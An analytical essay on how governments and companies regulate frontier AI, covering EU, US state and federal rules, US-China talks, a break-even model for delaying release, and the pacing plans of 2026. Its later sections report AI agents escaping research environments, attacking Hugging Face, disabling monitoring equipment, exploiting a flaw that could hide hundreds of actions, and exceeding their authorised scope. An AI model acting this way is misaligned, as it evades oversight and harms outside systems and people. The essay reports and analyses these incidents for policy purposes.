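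The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. Product law assesses a product for its intended purpose, but a model that can write both a poem and a computer virus has no single purpose. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added a separate tier for general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document them and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

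The dangers the preamble lists for this tier include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. These are close to the fears behind the nuclear comparison, but the duties are milder. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can continue training without waiting for an answer.

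The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and fine the developer. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That last power comes from product law and suits a model that the company runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

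The compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training and a regulator can check it against records. However, the preamble treats compute as only a rough measure of ability. Under the earlier assumptions for a 90-day run, about 3,200 H100 chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then in about two years a developer could match a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today while staying below the threshold. The Commission can manage this weakness by changing the threshold or designating smaller models individually, if its staff notice such models in time.

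### American state laws

The United States has no comprehensive AI law (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026). Legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July, but only a few concern frontier models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write and publish their own frameworks for catastrophic risks, and they can be fined for breaking them. The law doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet, so a company could make its framework easier to follow by promising little, though the public would be able to see what it had promised. Large developers must also publish what they find when they assess a new model, and the law protects staff who report serious dangers.

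New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes, and the final text omits the ban and follows California's more closely. The ban would have fallen between a disclosure rule and a licence, because developers would have decided for themselves whether to release a model, but a court could have ruled afterwards that they were wrong.

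Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Because models change so quickly, an annual audit will probably reveal more about a company's procedures than about the model it is currently selling. It could still catch a company that ignores its own framework, which California and New York cannot easily detect from published documents.

In California, SB 813 relies on state-approved private organisations to verify AI developers' safety work, and AB 1405 provides for the registration of AI auditors. Private auditors can hire specialists faster than a government office can, but they may be lenient with the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies officially recognised by American regulators gave top ratings to mortgage bonds whose issuers were paying them. An early version of SB 813 offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits,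 which would have made a lenient certificate more valuable.

California treats AI at work as a form of automation. Its ban on firing decisions made by AI alone applies to the employer's decision, regardless of which model the employer uses or how much compute went into it. But a manager who approves every AI recommendation in ten seconds may satisfy the law's wording without protecting anyone. The mammogram experiments described earlier showed how readily even experienced people accept a wrong suggestion. EU data protection law, which has restricted solely automated decisions since 2018, has the same problem.

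Federal action could override some of these laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

### Federal review before release

The American government's nearest approach to reviewing models before release is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to set up this procedure:

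1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building belongs in that group.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help defend critical infrastructure.

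The order sets deadlines for agencies but requires nothing of developers. It also says that the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval before release. Congress could still require either by law. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

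Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, puts more weight on the institutions the order creates, and calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment. Agencies with working tests and staff could run a compulsory review later if Congress asked for one. Unlike the compute thresholds, the NSA's threshold measures what a model can do, so it doesn't become obsolete when training gets cheaper. But it covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside it.

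The order combines all three approaches. Besides the review, it promotes resilience by telling agencies to strengthen their defences and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools. It also tells the Attorney General to enforce existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into computers, as supporters of the automation comparison would want. The order provides no new money for resilience. Officials only had to check whether existing grants could fund people developing ways to detect software flaws, and those grants would not replace a rural hospital's old equipment.

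The order's stated reasons are similarly mixed. It says that the government refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and that advanced AI brings new national security concerns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, independent outside review and board oversight. Trump called this self-policing, and there is no penalty for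 breaking the promise.

The nuclear industry also partly polices itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit plants and grade them. The grades matter because they can affect what an operator pays for insurance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant that the industry fails to correct. The Accord has no such backing from insurers or a regulator.

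Liability law might give the Accord some force, but only after somebody had been hurt. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. In a negligence case, a victim's lawyer could ask why a developer had skipped an audit that its main competitors had promised to carry out.

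### What happened to the licensing proposals

No jurisdiction is known to require a licence to train a frontier model. Some developers outside the United States need American export licences for their chips, but those depend on who is buying and where, not on how safe the planned model is.

China comes closest to licensing a release. Under its 2023 interim measures, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, it needs their acceptance before launch. Under a 2024 technical document, companies were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and their models had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. The document sorted 31 risks into five categories, the first being content that violates "core socialist values". The process is in effect a licence, but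 mainly for the content a model produces for the public. The measures don't cover training or models used only inside a company, which is where the escapes at OpenAI happened.

In the United States, licensing briefly looked possible. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, wanted a safety review like the one for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

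In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general models such as GPT-4. It did not become law. In April 2024, Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues proposed federal oversight aimed at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. They introduced a bill that December, but it expired when that Congress ended shortly afterward.

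President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Sinofsky attacked, required developers to submit reports and test results but did not require them to get permission. Its main threshold was 10^26 FLOP, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

California tried a stricter approach with SB 1047, which would have required developers to have a safety plan and a way to shut down a very large model before they began training it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. That objection fits the new-technology comparison. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by size but requires mostly disclosure, so his concern about size seems to have mattered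 less when the duties were lighter.

By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Blumenthal and Hawley tried again that September with a bill that Congress has not passed. It would require companies to submit advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that deployed systems without testing. The choice of department recalls the nuclear comparison, since its laboratories design American nuclear weapons.

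Competition with China and industry lobbying both made AI licensing harder to pass, but the nuclear precedent suggests it was also harder because AI companies had nothing to gain from a licence. When Congress introduced reactor licences in 1954, the federal government owned all the country's fissile material and private firms had no right to build reactors without its permission, so a licence allowed them to do something they otherwise couldn't. AI companies already had chips, data and customers when senators began discussing licences, so a licence could only restrict work they were already free to do.

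### The US–China channel

The AI agreement that most directly follows nuclear diplomacy is one between the United States and China to keep talking. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes texts in which both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither quoted passage limits what a company may train or release.

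The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for AI always to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), but the dialogue is a separate meeting of officials. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th, and Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, described it as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue took place.

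Some headlines compared the incident channel to the nuclear hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link. It carried text rather than speech so that each side could write in its own language and translate carefully. In 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate, so that nobody would mistake them for an attack.

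An AI channel could serve the same purpose. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche asking how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. But Johnson knew where his aircraft were, whereas a government can report only what its companies have noticed and told it. OpenAI's staff failed to recognise early signs of what its agents were doing.

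The channel also needs a definition of "incident". The investor Stephen Wu, in the same article, asks whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. The 1963 agreement could leave these questions open because it connected two leaders who would recognise a nuclear emergency. A better model for AI may be the Soviet–American agreement of 1971, in which each side promised to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. In 1987 the two countries added centres staffed around the clock to exchange routine notifications. AI incidents will probably be frequent and ambiguous, so a technical office would suit them better than a line between presidents.

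Even a well-designed communication channel fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although a direct telephone link had connected the two ministries since 2008.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November talks to cover how to test advanced models before release. Abiri wants to go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared test methods would be a modest start towards that, but an international licensing body is a much more distant prospect. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios argued at the UN Security Council in September against new international structures that could constrain innovation.

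Bessent also said after Shenzhen that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He gave two versions of the agreement in one interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One covered "any military decisions", the other only "major" military actions. The difference matters for missile defence systems, which may have seconds to respond and which a rule about major actions might not cover. No written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its published account of the meeting. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December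 at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could settle which version they meant.

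## How fast to release AI when the right comparison is uncertain

A government that can't tell which comparison fits AI still has to decide how quickly companies may release new models, even if it decides to let the companies choose. People have argued for at least five different speeds.

| Pace | What happens to a new frontier model | Comparison that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Nobody may build it | Nuclear weapons, or a rival species |
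| Hold until safety is shown | It waits until the developer has convinced an authority | Nuclear reactors |
| Staged release | A few users get it first, and access widens as evidence accumulates | Reactors, and in part the new-technology comparison |
| Release and correct | Anyone may use it, and governments act on harms they can demonstrate | New technology |
| No special limit | Existing law applies to whoever uses it | Automation |

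Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Ordinary models could still be sold, so someone would have to decide where superintelligence begins.

In *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, the law scholar Frazier (2026) defends something close to release and correct. He wants "permissionless innovation" for most AI, which he calls Boring AI, and would let regulators intervene only against "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". He also wants AI laws to expire unless legislators renew them, and to require data on whether they work. Requiring proven risks is a problem because the first proof that a model is dangerous may be the damage it does. A test could provide that proof earlier, but only if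 someone runs it before release.

The comparisons only loosely match how fast people want to release AI. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he sees AI as a race, a reason that belongs to the nuclear comparison. Kluth quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Elon Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies can keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would protect people from misuse, but a rule about public release would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running in OpenAI's own tests.

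### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company has finished a model and a regulator could delay its release to check it. The delay has a cost C, such as the benefits that the public goes without. Releasing the model unchecked causes a loss L with probability p, and checking it first averts a fraction r of that expected loss. Immediate release then has an expected cost of pL, while delay costs C + (1 − r)pL. Delay is the better choice if

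p · r · L > C

If C is 1, L is 200 and r is 0.5, the break-even probability is 1 / (0.5 × 200), or 1%. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning and don't describe any real model.

People who hold the three views disagree about more than p. The next table gives each view invented values, with L at 200 throughout.

| Comparison | p | r | C | Loss averted by checking | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
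| Nuclear | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 1% |
| New technology | 1% | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Automation | 0.1% | 0.05 | 2 | 0.01 | 20% |

Supporters of the new-technology comparison put r low because a criminal who can't get the new model will soon have an open-weight one nearly as good. They put C higher because a delay also keeps the model from defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan add the loss of liberty, and their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a Senate bill from 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but the law that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Supporters of the automation comparison put r lower still because they think the danger depends on the task, which an examiner can't know before someone chooses it.

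Changing someone's estimate of p may therefore not change her view on checking. If a supporter of the new-technology comparison raised her estimate of p from 1% to 5%, checking would avert a loss of 1 but still cause a loss of 2. Evidence about r, such as how much testers find in a month or how soon open models catch up, might influence her more than another argument about catastrophe.

The length of the delay matters too. Suppose p is 1%, so the expected loss is 2, and each month of waiting forgoes benefits worth 0.25. If the first month of testing averts 30% of the loss, it saves 0.6, for a net gain of 0.35. If three more months avert another 20%, they save 0.4 but forgo 0.75, so the four months together only break even. Staged release can reduce the forgone benefits further because some people already have the model while testing continues.

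Waiting is much harder to justify for a company that does it alone. If three companies each contribute a third of the danger and only one pauses to check, r falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 and the break-even probability rises to 3%. The company also gives up sales by waiting, while most of the loss it averts would have fallen on other people. A delay can therefore be right for society even when every company considering it sees it as a bad decision.

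### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor object to putting any number on p. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate it. A forecaster can count similar past events, but AI catastrophes have no good precedents. She can calculate from a theory, but no theory of how AI would cause extinction is precise enough. Or she can use her own judgement, but nobody can check whether she judges such rare events well.

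Published guesses about the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on ordinary questions) gave 0.38%. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 put the chance above 10% within a decade. These people weren't estimating the risk from releasing one model, so their figures don't belong in the formula. But estimates that differ by a factor of more than 25 could reverse many decisions.

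Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to a fixed probability for a different reason. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because he thinks the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and good choices can make it very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would notice. This is a serious gap, because a company that can reduce p still needs some idea of its size to know when it has done enough.

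The formula is useful even without an estimate of p, because people only have to judge whether p is above or below the break-even point. The one-month check above is worthwhile if p exceeds about 0.4%, so someone who thinks p is somewhere between 1% and 20% can support it without narrowing that range. The same person wouldn't know whether to support a delay with a break-even point of 10%.

It is also easy to abuse. Anyone who sets L at a million can justify the original delay with a probability of one in 500,000, which no evidence could confirm or rule out. Arguments from extinction tend to work this way, which is a good reason to ask what specific harm a check would prevent.

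Narayanan and Kapoor also object that restrictions can increase risk by leaving a country unprepared when a dangerous ability spreads anyway. In the example, a delay might avert half of a loss of 200 now but make a later loss of 400 more likely. They ask advocates of restriction where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models or limit the movement of researchers between countries. Unless advocates set a limit, they expect the demands to keep growing as models improve. These objections are strongest against withholding an ability for years and much weaker against a month of testing, especially if defenders use the month to repair their systems.

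### Waiting for information

Defenders of precaution don't think unreliable risk estimates are a reason to keep releasing AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects giving some risks low priority because they are speculative, or leaving them for later because they are not immediate enough.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more exact version of the argument in 1974. They considered a developer who could build on wild land now or later. Building is irreversible, and the developer may learn more about the land's value by waiting, so leaving it alone has a value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Similarly, a company that holds back a model's weights in May can still release them in June, but it can't take them back once it has published them.

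Suppose a developer runs a model on its own computers and, after the first signs of trouble, could withdraw it soon enough to prevent 80% of the loss. The remaining loss is 40, so the break-even probability for the original check rises from 1% to 5%. It stays at 1% for published weights, which can't be withdrawn. The same doubts can therefore justify releasing a hosted model and holding back an open one. But withdrawal doesn't help if the harm is permanent, as it would be if someone had already released an engineered virus.

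Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then, because studying the dangers of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

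Delay also does irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if better AI would speed up medicine, some people will die because it came late. The case for precaution is stronger than the case for speed when society could not recover from the possible loss. For ordinary harms, the irreversible losses from delay have to be weighed against those from release.

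OpenAI's pause in September 2026 offers some evidence of how much people can learn in a short time. The company stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and move between systems, and OpenAI repaired these before it resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one discovery was a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool widely used outside OpenAI.

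Eleven days were therefore enough to find real dangers, but not to remove them all. In October two of OpenAI's agents disabled equipment meant to monitor them. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told both groups it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

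### What companies did in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage. But it removed the commitment to pause in close races, which are especially dangerous in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

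OpenAI slowed its model development in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the company's Critical level for hacking. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it added safeguards. It also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

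OpenAI released Astra in stages in September. Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking ability. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and the public still depends on those refusals working. OpenAI can enforce this division because it keeps the model's weights. The restriction gives testers time to find flaws in their own systems before attackers have the same tool.

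OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This comes close to holding a model until its developer can show that it is safe, except that OpenAI was judging its own model. The public lost little, since GPT-6 Astra remained available.

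Mark Zuckerberg used a similar case to argue against coordination. ETV Bharat reported in September that he cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns and implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Companies do hold models back when they see a problem. The argument is weaker for problems they overlook, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders also rarely hear about delays that a company considered and rejected.

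Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported him. Common Dreams reports that employees of AI companies have also given warnings, and that some fear the newest models are already becoming too powerful to control.

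The governments whose cooperation Amodei needed were less welcoming. Trump rejected the slowdown. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Its suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

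Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that every company joined would tend to keep the leader in front. That is a reason to give the decision to someone other than the leader, but it doesn't show that the present speed is safe.

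### The plans of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each published a further plan. Amodei's outlines a law that would make frontier companies assess risks before release and whenever they start training a new model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that his precedents are aviation, medicines and bank supervision; but the powers he describes are much like those of a reactor regulator.

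The most unusual part is a limit on how soon companies can use new AI models to improve AI. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. If the new model would let researchers work 20% faster than the old one, a 75-day wait would set them back about 12 days. If it would double their speed, the same wait would set them back more than five weeks. The rule would therefore have little effect on a laboratory that gains only a little speed from each new model, and a much larger effect on one where the runaway cycle that people fear is beginning.

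Anthropic's own version is milder, with a waiting period of 14 days that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). On the same assumptions, that wait means losing about two days of progress, or a week if the model doubles researchers' speed. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

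OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Shared standards would address the problem of one company pausing while others continue.

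OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln q)

Here q is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and, unlike an exam, doesn't run out of hard questions. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits it is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It is also a poor guide to whether a model will obey a restriction.

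The larger difference between the plans is who decides. OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories and doesn't say who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei wants a law because one careless company could endanger everyone. Under his plan, a qualified agency would set the thresholds. thezvi doubts that the required risk reports would have much force, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and kept another for its real decisions. Some safety experts think the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

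### Measures that both sides accept

Some opponents have looked for policies that don't depend on settling who is right. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same year in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The article grew out of a workshop where some of the group had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

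Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides also agree that such a system would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or lost its usefulness. When the article appeared, three members of the *AI 2027* team had median forecasts for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

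Their shared policies are fairly specific:

- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, explain why they think a system is safe, and let information about incidents reach the public quickly.
- Independent auditors should examine models during training and again at the end of it.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models for safety.
- Governments should hire people who can evaluate AI, and should organise defences that AI companies can't build themselves.
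- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions.

Both groups also want AI to spread through the economy, partly so that defenders learn to use it. They would treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, because they expect tests to miss some of the ways models depart from their developers' intentions. They disagree about much stronger systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on outside controls as well as alignment, while *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

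The policies have held up better than one of the shared predictions. The article predicted that before strong AGI, AI would function mostly as a tool and would not operate autonomously for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents kept up their scheme for most of a week. The incident strengthens the case for auditing during training, since an audit at release would have come too late.

These measures would also improve the calculation the two groups can't agree on. Incident reports provide evidence about p, outside evaluation can raise r, and better defences reduce L. None of these measures requires a long delay. However, auditors need real access, which can conflict with companies' need to protect their secrets. thezvi reports that the laboratories are giving evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access the laboratories promised.
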